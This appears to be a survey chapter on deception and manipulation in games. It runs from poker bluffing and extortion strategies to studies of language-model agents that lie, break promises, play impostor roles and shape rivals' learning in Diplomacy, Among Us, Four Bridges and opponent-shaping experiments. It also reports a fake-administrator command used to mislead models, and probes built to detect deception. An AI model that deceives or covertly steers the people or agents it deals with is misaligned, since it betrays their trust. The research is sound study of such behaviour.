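| Size of bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | Chance that the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
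| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

Larger bets allow more bluffing because the opponent has to risk more to expose a bluff.

At these frequencies, bluffs earn nothing on average, but they increase what the bettor wins with strong hands. Suppose the pot and the bet are both $10 and the bettor is equally likely to have a strong or a worthless hand. A bettor who never bluffs wins $10 with each strong hand and nothing with each worthless one, an average of $5. A bettor who also bets half of the worthless hands gets called half the time, so strong hands now win an average of $15. Worthless hands still win nothing on average, so the overall average is $7.50.

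Even an opponent who knows all this can't prevent it, because the bettor averages $7.50 however often the opponent calls. In the valve example, the buyer could ignore the bids once it knew how often incapable suppliers made false claims, but a poker player who ignores bets will either pay off strong hands or give up pots to weak ones.

### A complete small game

Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of poker in 1950 that can be solved by hand. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put 1 in the pot and receive one card. Player one may check or bet 1. After a check, player two has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls or folds, and the higher card wins if nobody folds.

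In equilibrium, the players act as follows, where a is any number from 0 to 1/3 that player one chooses:

| Card | Player one's first move | Player one facing a bet | Player two after a check | Player two facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Bet with probability 3a | Call | Bet | Call |
| Queen | Check | Call with probability a + 1/3 | Check | Call with probability 1/3 |
| Jack | Bet with probability a | Fold | Bet with probability 1/3 | Fold |

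The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so the formulas above require a quarter of bets to be bluffs and two thirds of bluffs to be called. When a = 1/3, player one always bets a king and bets a jack a third of the time, so a quarter of the bets player two faces when holding the queen are bluffs. When player one bluffs with the jack, player two is equally likely to hold the king, which always calls, or the queen, which calls a third of the time, so two thirds of bluffs are called overall.

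Player one loses an average of 1/18 per hand, even if it sets a to 0 and never bluffs. Player two, however, needs to bluff. If a rule stopped player two from betting a jack, player one could safely fold a queen to any bet and would win 1/18 per hand instead of losing it.

### Programs that learned to bluff

Full-sized poker is far too large to solve by hand. In 2015, a group at the University of Alberta introduced Cepheus, which plays the two-player, fixed-bet form of Texas hold 'em. On average, even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of the standard forced bet per game against it. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player hold 'em with no limit on bets.

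Both programs learned by playing against copies of themselves and shifting towards actions that would have earned more. Nobody told them to bluff. If a program bets only strong hands, its copies learn to fold, and betting a weak hand then becomes profitable. The program can learn this without any concept of belief.

### Rewarding an agent for hiding its role

With three or more players, two can gain by combining against another, so talk can matter even if payoffs always sum to zero. Each player then has to work out whom to trust, which is the central problem in hidden-role games. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these as games between an uninformed majority and a smaller, informed team hidden among them.

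Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents to play Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and kill him first. A green soldier earns points by cutting down trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to, and the soldiers cannot talk, so they can reveal or hide their roles only by how they move and shoot.

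The researchers gave red a bonus for misleading the others, using a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. To estimate how another soldier would interpret an action, red divides the probability that a red soldier would take it by the probability that an average soldier would, given what the observer already believes. Bayes' rule would multiply the observer's probability that the acting soldier is red by this ratio, ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action lowers that probability.

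Suppose a blue soldier thinks another soldier has a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. If green soldiers walk towards trees 60% of the time and the others do so 10% of the time, the average weighted by these beliefs is 20%. If a red soldier walks towards a tree, ρ is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the observer's probability that it is red falls to 10% and red earns a bonus of 0.69. Red earns nothing for acting innocent when no one could interpret the action, and very little for trying to fool a soldier that already knows red's role.

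| Result | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 | 0.617 |
| Red's average score, from −10 to 10 | −8.71 | −7.21 |

A blue soldier that only counted the players on each team would have scored 0.659 on the first measure, so the deceptive red players seem to have left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. This is uncertain, because each average comes from only four training runs and the margins of error include 0.659. Deceiving blue helped red very little, since red still lost most of the time.

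Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either worth less to red than they had expected or too hard to learn. Green did become deceptive, although it had no conflict with anyone. They suspect that red learned to pass as green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from shooting it. An agent may thus start deceiving others because another agent has made honesty risky.

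### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack on a defended territory usually fails unless another unit supports it, so players need allies, but nothing binds an ally to help.

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy with people and negotiated in ordinary English. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining a fairly small language model with planning algorithms and reaching human-level play after extensive training on human games. Meta designed Cicero to be largely honest. The planner chose its moves and the language model wrote messages to match them, so Cicero was meant to offer support only when it planned to give it.

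Park and colleagues argued in 2024 that Cicero deceived people anyway. In one example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany.

Cicero revised its plans throughout the game, so it could make a sincere promise and break it later, which would not count as deception under Ward and colleagues' definition. But a change of plan does not explain the North Sea case well, because Cicero agreed on the attack with Germany before it reassured England. Perhaps the planner had not adopted the attack when the language model agreed to it, in which case Cicero may have misled Germany as well. Settling this would require comparing each message with Cicero's plan at that moment.

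*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a Meta dataset with 40,000 games and 13 million messages from people and Cicero, but few labels marking which messages were deceptive. It is doubtful that Cicero won because of its messages. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributed its success mainly to better strategy.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training, but Duffy and colleagues found that general-purpose language models can play Diplomacy if they receive a clear written description of the board. Each model they compared played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. A model's score combined how long it survived, how many supply centres it held and how quickly it won. Average scores ranged from 29.4 for Gemma-3-12B to 41.2 for OpenAI's o3.

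The researchers also tracked promises made by four models in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another judged whether each model kept them in its next orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%.

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10% to 30% |
| Not to attack | 19% to 49% |
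| To join an attack | 60% to 78% |
| To support another player's unit | 66% to 76% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models may have understood which promises would limit their freedom most. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a correct order. The game rejected 6–14% of all orders, and support orders were frequently invalid. Because the judge also counted failures to act as broken promises, some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes. The figures do not show whether a model meant to keep a promise when it made it.

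Negotiation may even have restrained the strongest player, o3. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 in games without negotiation but by only 0.65 in games with it, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 formed alliances and then held back from taking its allies' territory.

In another experiment, the researchers told a model playing Turkey which method to use to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command succeeded 31% of the time. The fake command is manipulative as well as deceptive because it exploits the way language models process instructions. Since the researchers chose the method, these results show how easily Mistral-Small could be misled, but not how often other models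 would choose to mislead it.

### Impostors in Among Us

In the video game Among Us, crewmates complete tasks while a few impostors try to kill them without being seen. When someone reports a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. Players can check a claim against what they saw, so an impostor has to behave and talk convincingly.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 text-based games with 18 models. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. They gave the models the rules but no examples of deception, and used the Elo system from chess to rate each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate. Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve tasks, such as DeepSeek R1, were much better impostors than the other models but about equal to them as crewmates. This suggests that the training improved deception more than detection, although an impostor's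 rating also depends on how well it moves and chooses its victims.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also detected deception from a model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on texts about honesty and dishonesty, then applied it to the game. Given one deceptive and one non-deceptive output, it would rate the deceptive one as more deceptive about 99% of the time. However, deception in the game was closely correlated with being an impostor, so the classifier may partly have been detecting the role.

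In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied what impostors say by running 1,100 games in which every player used the language model Llama 3.2. Another model classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as vague or evasive and 2.2% as plainly false. Neither kind reliably predicted who won. Deceptive statements were more common in games with more ejections, and Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to social pressure. But players talk before every vote, so games with more ejections may simply have contained more talk.

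*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) moved the game into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where an impostor can pretend to do a task or run away from a body. Twelve models played 1,152 matches, each with two impostors and six crewmates. The best impostor, Gemini-3-flash, won 70.8% of its matches, and the worst two won 36.5%.

In a separate set of 192 matches, impostors' actions predicted victory better than their words did. Winning correlated most strongly with killing while avoiding witnesses (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). The correlation was 0.16 for accusing someone else and almost zero for inventing an alibi. These figures probably exaggerate the importance of non-verbal deception, because impostors usually need to kill to win, so any count of kills will tend to rise with victories, however deceptive the kills are. The three best impostors faked tasks 6.6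 times as often as the three worst, but in the 192 matches faking tasks had almost no relation to winning.

Ahn and colleagues found that good impostors were usually good crewmates too, which seems to conflict with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's result. Crewmates may have needed different skills in the two games. In the 192 matches, crewmates won 98 times by finishing their tasks and only seven times by voting out the impostors, so a model could do well as a crewmate without detecting any lies.

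The software around a model also affected win rates. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, changing how the crewmates remembered events and made plans cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. A win rate therefore depends on the setup as well as the model, and Ahn and colleagues call their measurements "game-bounded".

### Deception without an assigned role

An impostor has to mislead other players to play well. But *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which no player has to deceive anyone. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one called the death room. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two that share get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room.

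If all four agents knew which room was the death room, the best arrangement would give two of them 2 points and the other two 1 point, an average of 1.5. If one uninformed agent enters the death room, the other three can each get 2. The informed agent then gains about half a point from the mistake, and the victim loses 2.5.

Eight recent models each played the informed agent 49 times, and 73% of the runs were deceptive. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception was broad and included staying silent. Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room, which many philosophers would call keeping others in the dark rather than deceiving them. The two Claude models would still count as deceptive under a narrower definition, because they proposed the death room to another agent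 in 82% and 90% of their runs.

The deceptive agents gained little from deception. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of all runs, and the figure varied little with its behaviour. Honest agents did about as well because others often ignored them. Even when the informed agent named the death room, at least one other agent entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% when it did not name the room. The uninformed agents did not know that anyone had special information, so a true warning could look like an attempt to keep a good room.

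Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew, without saying which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Among honest runs, the share in which someone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. Knowing that someone was informed gave the others a reason to ask questions and to believe the answers. The announcement also led to more outright lies by the agents that still tried to hide the truth. The number of runs with false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the agent denied having the information.

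### Whether the results carry over

Casey and colleagues expect the behaviour they measured to matter outside the game, since agents at work also have goals and private information, and nobody usually tells them to deceive. But the researchers told each agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, which makes silence look like part of the rules. They acknowledge that a model may care less about the consequences of deception in a game. When they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 changed much, and it still deceived in 76% of runs. The other models could have been indifferent to harm, or they could have doubted that anyone could really die in Minecraft.

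Everyone at a poker table accepts bluffing, so someone who bluffs there every night may still be honest at work. A model could make the same distinction. That makes impostor games better evidence of how well a model can deceive than of whether it will deceive when others expect honesty. Diplomacy is somewhat more informative because players can choose to keep their promises, but experienced players still expect betrayal.

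There is some evidence that a model's honesty in games is connected to its honesty elsewhere. Casey and colleagues tested two methods that members of their team had helped to develop in settings where models report on themselves. One shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and the other trains the model on honest answers. In Four Bridges, these methods reduced deception by the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B from 86% of runs to 0% and 6%. The share of runs in which the model got a food room to itself also fell, from 80% to 27% and 37%, partly because the other agents could act faster on its warnings. The results show that honesty learned elsewhere can carry over into a game, but finding out whether a model that deceives in a game will also deceive a customer requires tests where the agent has a job to do, such as running a business.

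## Steering a rival that learns

Bluffs and lies change what a rival believes. If the rival learns from experience, an agent can also change what the rival experiences. Suppose a valve maker competes with a firm whose software sets prices by trial and error. If the valve maker undercuts the software after every price cut and leaves it alone after every rise, the software will learn to keep its prices high. This requires no false statement, since every price is genuine and the software has accurate records of its own sales.

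### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. When the same players meet many times, it seems that neither could force an unfair share on the other, because the other could retaliate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found simple strategies that do force such a share. One of them depends only on what happened in the previous round:

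| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the rival cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but simple bookkeeping gives the same result. Over a long game, let a be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, b the share in which only the extortioner does, and c the share in which only the rival does. The extortioner cooperates in a + b of the rounds. By the table, it also cooperates in (11/13)a + (1/2)b + (7/26)c of them. Setting these equal and multiplying by 26 gives

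7c = 4a + 13b

Now consider the quantity (extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (rival's payoff − 1). It is −4 when both cooperate, −13 when only the extortioner does, 7 when only the rival does, and 0 when neither does. Its average over the game is 7c − 4a − 13b, which is zero. On average, therefore,

extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (rival's payoff − 1)

This argument holds however the rival plays, so the rival cannot change the relationship. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory would not help the rival.

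The rival can still affect how much they both earn. If it always defects, each gets 1. If it always cooperates, b is zero and the players never both defect, so a is 7/11 and c is 4/11. The rival then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, the most it can get, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. A rival that adapts to earn as much as possible will therefore learn to cooperate every time, even though the extortioner keeps betraying it.

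The 3 in the equation is the extortion factor, written χ. For any χ of 1 or more, the four chances of cooperating are 1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0, where φ can be any positive number up to 1/(4χ + 1). The example above uses φ = 1/26. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formulas give tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move and treats both players equally.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff | Rival's payoff |
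|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

These are the payoffs when the rival cooperates fully. As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the rival's approaches 1, which it could get by always defecting, so an extortioner that demands too much leaves the rival almost no reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson simulated a rival that kept making small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its own payoff. With χ = 5, they ran ten versions that differed in which habits the rival could change most easily. In all ten, the rival ended up giving the extortioner the maximum payoff of 3.94. Many more trials gave the same result, but Press and Dyson did not prove that it always happens.

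A player can also fix the rival's average payoff at any level from 1 to 3. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 4/5, 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 in the four situations gives the rival an average of exactly 2, whatever the rival does. By changing the level slowly in response to the rival's behaviour, the player can reward almost any habit. The player might give the rival close to 3 when its last 1,000 moves contain a particular pattern and close to 1 when they don't. A rival that adjusts its play to raise its own payoff would then learn the pattern, even if the pattern had no other use.

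### When extortion fails

Extortion works less well on a rival that realises the extortioner might change its strategy. Such a rival can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope of getting better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and is no longer paying attention, refusing can't win better terms, so the rival does best to give in.

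Two extortioners also do badly against each other. If both use χ = 3, each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Eventually they both defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again.

In 2013, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, and separately Christian Hilbe and colleagues, objected that extortioners would rarely take over a population. In a population of extortioners, everyone earns about 1, but a rare player that always cooperates earns 1.91 and can spread. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, everyone earns 3, but a rare extortioner earns only 1. Extortion is therefore not an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. Press and Dyson's result is about one opponent at a time, although their title refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary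 opponent". Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, admired their paper but complained of the hype and misinterpretation around it.

The objection has less force when a single extortioner faces a single learner, because the extortioner never plays another extortioner. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Knowing they faced a computer may have mattered because people see little point in punishing a machine to change its behavior.

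A rival can resist by refusing to adapt. Against a rival that always plays tit-for-tat, an extortioner with any χ above 1 ends up with 1 per round, but it gets 3 if it lowers χ to 1 and starts by cooperating. An extortioner that learns will therefore do better by becoming fair. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

The advantage thus goes to the player that commits to a strategy while the other adjusts. In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 2 points each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and each lose 5. A driver who can commit to going straight gets 3, because the other driver would rather have 1 than lose 5.

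Clempner uses this structure to model manipulation in *Un juego de manipulación basado en estrategias maquiavélicas* (2022). The manipulators commit first and partly control both what the other players know and what they receive. Clempner then looks for the arrangement that makes the others most likely to accept the manipulators' proposal, and gives an example of manipulating emotions in a negotiation. Real commitments can be harder to make, since a driver who has promised to go straight may still swerve at the last moment.

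### Looking ahead to the rival's next lesson

Press and Dyson found their strategies through algebra, but a program can discover such strategies in training through opponent shaping. An agent that uses opponent shaping chooses actions for their effect on what another agent will learn to do. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) started this line of research by introducing a method called LOLA.

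Let x be a number that describes the agent's strategy, y a number that describes the rival's, and V₁ and V₂ their average payoffs. An ordinary learner changes x in whatever direction increases V₁, as if y would stay the same. LOLA instead works as follows:

1. It predicts the rival's next learning step, Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y, where η is the size of the steps the rival takes.
2. It estimates its own payoff after that step, which is about V₁ + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y.
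3. It works out how changing x would change this estimate, including the effect of x on Δy.

The direction in which LOLA changes x is then

∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

An ordinary learner would use only the first part. The added part multiplies the agent's gain from a change in the rival's strategy by the agent's effect on what the rival learns.

A small example shows how this can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability y in each round. After the rival cooperates, the agent cooperates with probability x, and after the rival defects, the agent always defects. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are

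V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²
V₂ = 1 − y + 4xy − xy²

At x = y = 0.5, ∂V₁/∂x is −0.75, so an ordinary learner returns favours less often. But ∂V₁/∂y is 3, because the agent gains when the rival cooperates more, and ∂²V₂/∂x∂y is also 3, because the rival has more reason to cooperate when the agent returns favours more often. LOLA's gradient for x is therefore −0.75 + 9η. If η is above about 0.083, this gradient is positive and LOLA returns favours more often, accepting a loss now to influence what the rival learns.

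*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents (2020)* distinguishes steering a rival's learning from anticipating its next step. In the paper's example, an agent that predicts a new value of y but ignores its own effect on that value still has a reason to return fewer favours, because ∂V₁/∂x is negative for every y above zero. The agent learns to reciprocate only if it accounts for that effect.

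Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation brings −1 a round and mutual defection brings −2:

| Players | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 each |
| LOLA against an ordinary learner | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the learner |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |

Against a LOLA agent, an ordinary learner gets less than its rival but more than it would against another ordinary learner. Two LOLA agents usually learn something like tit-for-tat. An agent that looks a step further ahead, expecting its rival to use LOLA, does worse against a LOLA agent than a second LOLA agent would, getting −1.17 instead of −1.04.

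LOLA depends on detailed information about the rival. In another game, two agents collected red and blue coins. An agent gained 1 point for each coin it took, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. LOLA agents that could see each other's internal settings took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer those settings from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins indiscriminately.

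LOLA also assumes that its rival is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *LOQA (2024)* describes two later methods that address LOLA's weaknesses. COLA tries to remove this inconsistency, and SOS combines LOLA with a more stable way of learning.

### Shaping between language models

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. The later method M-FOS, introduced in 2022, treats the rival's whole course of learning as one long game. The rival updates its strategy between episodes, and the shaping agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings it the most reward over many updates, without needing a formula for how the rival learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA's rediscovery of tit-for-tat surprised its developers, and M-FOS independently found a solution that human theorists, including Press and Dyson, had only recently identified.

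Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, extended this approach to language models. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, each of which chose its moves by producing a single letter. In each trial, the models played five episodes of 20 rounds. The target updated its strategy after every episode to increase its own reward. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. It also received a running count of past outcomes, which showed how the target's behaviour was changing.

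| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its target more than extortion could. The temptation payoff was 4, so an extortioner of Press and Dyson's kind could get at most 3.67, because the target could always secure 1 by defecting. This target ended up with 0.10 because it learned badly. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady long enough to keep the target cooperating, and finally withdrew its cooperation gradually. By then the target rarely defected, so it may have had few chances to discover that defecting paid better. The final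 scores come from games played after training had stopped, so it is unclear how long the target would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

In matching pennies, a player can avoid losing on average by choosing at random. The shaper still won nearly every round, which means the target had become almost entirely predictable.

The shaper's extra information was not enough to explain these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection and matching pennies about even. In chicken, the informed learner seemed to have an advantage, scoring 2.60 against 1.38. But when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, which changed how that player started out, the informed learner scored 1 and the other player scored 3, whereas the shaper won with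 either set of letters.

In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Ordinary learners settled for hare in 90% of runs, but with a shaper they always learned to hunt stag. For the last game in the table, the researchers changed only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, raising it from 3 to 6. The target still had the usual incentive to defect, but the shaper taught it to cooperate, and the target's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Whether shaping led to exploitation or cooperation therefore depended on what the shaper gained from each.

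Rewarding the shaper for the other player's payoff as well as its own does not guarantee a fair result. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered using the sum of both payoffs as the reward, but in equilibrium the shaper would then cooperate while the target defected.

The experiments used one very small model and games with two moves, so they show that one language model can shape another's learning, but not how well this would work in a negotiation. The target also updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. Many deployed models don't learn from each conversation this way, but a developer could expose a model to the same kind of influence by later training it on records of its dealings with other agents.

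### Reasoning one level deeper

An agent can also exploit a rival by modelling how it reasons. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study agents that differ in how many levels of reasoning they can represent. Each agent can model only rivals that reason less deeply than it does.

They illustrate this with 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money. The receiver thinks the sender must be one of two types. A selfish sender starts with a low offer and raises it after a refusal, so its low offers are worth refusing. A random sender ignores refusals, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

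A sender that reasons more deeply can predict all of this and pretend to be random. It opens with a generous offer that a selfish sender would almost never make, then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them, because a random sender is as likely to produce a series of low offers as any other particular series. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

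The receiver mistakenly compares only the explanations it already has. A random sender chooses among 11 possible offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the chance of six offers in a row at 0.2 or below is about 1 in 2,400. Such a run should make the receiver doubt that the sender is random, but the receiver has already almost ruled out the only alternative it knows.

In *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting*, Brok (2023) simulated agents playing Colored Trails, a game in which two players trade coloured chips to reach different goals. Neither knows the other's goal, but each can send a message naming its own, truthfully or not. Deeper reasoning about each other helped agents more than being able to lie, and overall, honest agents did as well as those that could lie.

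### How a target can notice

The receiver in the ultimatum game does not have to understand the sender's plan to see that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues add a warning system to it, which they call ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). The system makes two checks against each type of sender the receiver can imagine:

- Typical behaviour: does the pattern of offers look like what this type would produce? A long run of identical offers does not look random, for example.
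- Expected reward: has the receiver earned about as much as it should have earned from this type?

If no type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that it cannot model the sender and refuses every offer for the rest of the game. This costs the receiver money too, but the threat can deter a sender that knows about the warning system and can predict when the receiver will stop accepting offers. In a zero-sum game, where refusing to cooperate is no threat, the receiver instead acts to limit its worst-case losses.

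In one version of the simulation, the warning system reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still deceived the receiver by pretending to be random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount.

The receiver also has to decide how suspicious to be. Under strict settings, it mistakes a truly random sender for an impostor and gives up offers worth accepting. Some settings cut its earnings against a deceptive sender by more than half, because the sender triggered the alarm or refused to deal. Alon and colleagues found no settings that were best against every kind of sender. A receiver could try to reason more deeply instead, but that might start an arms race that consumes a lot of resources.

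### Which of these cases are manipulation?

To help sort these cases, the table checks each one for harm and covertness, two of Carroll and colleagues' marks of manipulation. One test of whether influence depends on being covert is whether it would still work if the target knew about it. In the last column, an informed target is assumed to do whatever serves it best.

| Case | Is the target worse off than without the steering? | Would it still work on an informed target? |
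|---|---|---|
| Extortion by a player that will not change its strategy | Not compared with mutual defection | Yes |
| Language model shaped to accept 0.10 | Yes | No, because it could defect and get at least 1 |
| Language model shaped to hunt stag | No | Yes |
| Receiver that thinks the sender is random | Yes | No, because it could refuse low offers |

The shaped prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game are the clearest examples of manipulation. The sender in the ultimatum game also deceives without making a statement, since it deliberately leads the receiver to believe that it acts randomly. Alon and colleagues class opponent shaping as a direct form of manipulation because the shaper interferes with how its victim learns rather than what it sees. That description would include teaching a rival to hunt stag, which leaves the rival better off, so someone who thinks manipulation must be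 harmful would reject the classification.

Extortion is harder to classify. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's strategies as allowing both manipulation and extortion. An extortioner that announces its four probabilities is making a threat, and the rival can understand it and still have good reason to give in. If the extortioner hides its strategy, the rival may learn to cooperate without realising why cooperating raises its payoff. Both players' payoffs are the same in either case.

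The software that learned to keep its prices high does not represent its competitor, so it does not detect the competitor's influence. But the firm that uses the software might look at the competitor's prices, understand what was happening and be glad of the higher profits. Whether the influence is covert therefore depends on whether its target is the software or the firm.

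## How selection acts on deceivers and their targets

An agent that shapes a learning rival has to plan ahead or learn from the results, but a population can become deceptive without any of its members doing either. Suppose that some suppliers always promise delivery in six weeks, that others promise only what they can do, and that no supplier ever reconsiders its habit. Suppliers that win few contracts close, and new ones copy the bids of those that survive. If false promises win more contracts, they will become more common. Among animals, inheritance takes the place of copying. A *Photuris* firefly imitates another species' flash because its ancestors got food by doing so.

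### Growth and stability

Biologists and economists often describe this process with the replicator equation. If x is the share of a population that uses some strategy, π is that strategy's average payoff and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(π − π̄)

where dx/dt is the speed at which the share changes. Suppose 20% of suppliers lie and earn 3 each, while the rest earn 2. The average is 2.2, so the liars' share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per unit of time. That rate will change as liars become more common, because buyers respond to them.

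Rare cooperators can invade a population of extortioners, so extortion is not evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, against each alternative, it earns strictly more when a small enough share of the population uses that alternative and everyone else uses the strategy. It is neutrally stable if it earns at least as much. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts near an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it, while one that starts near a neutrally stable strategy stays close but may never return.

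In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while the defectors each get 1, so defection is evolutionarily stable. Cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while the cooperators each get 3. A claim that deception is evolutionarily stable among fireflies or language-model agents needs evidence that a few honest newcomers would do worse than the deceivers around them.

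### Why liars and believers cycle

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, study a contest between a population of senders and a population of receivers. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it, truthfully or not. A receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The sender gains b_s if the receiver is wrong about the coin and loses c_s if the receiver is right. The receiver gains b_r for being right and loses c_r for being wrong. Agents keep their roles and copy only others in the same role.

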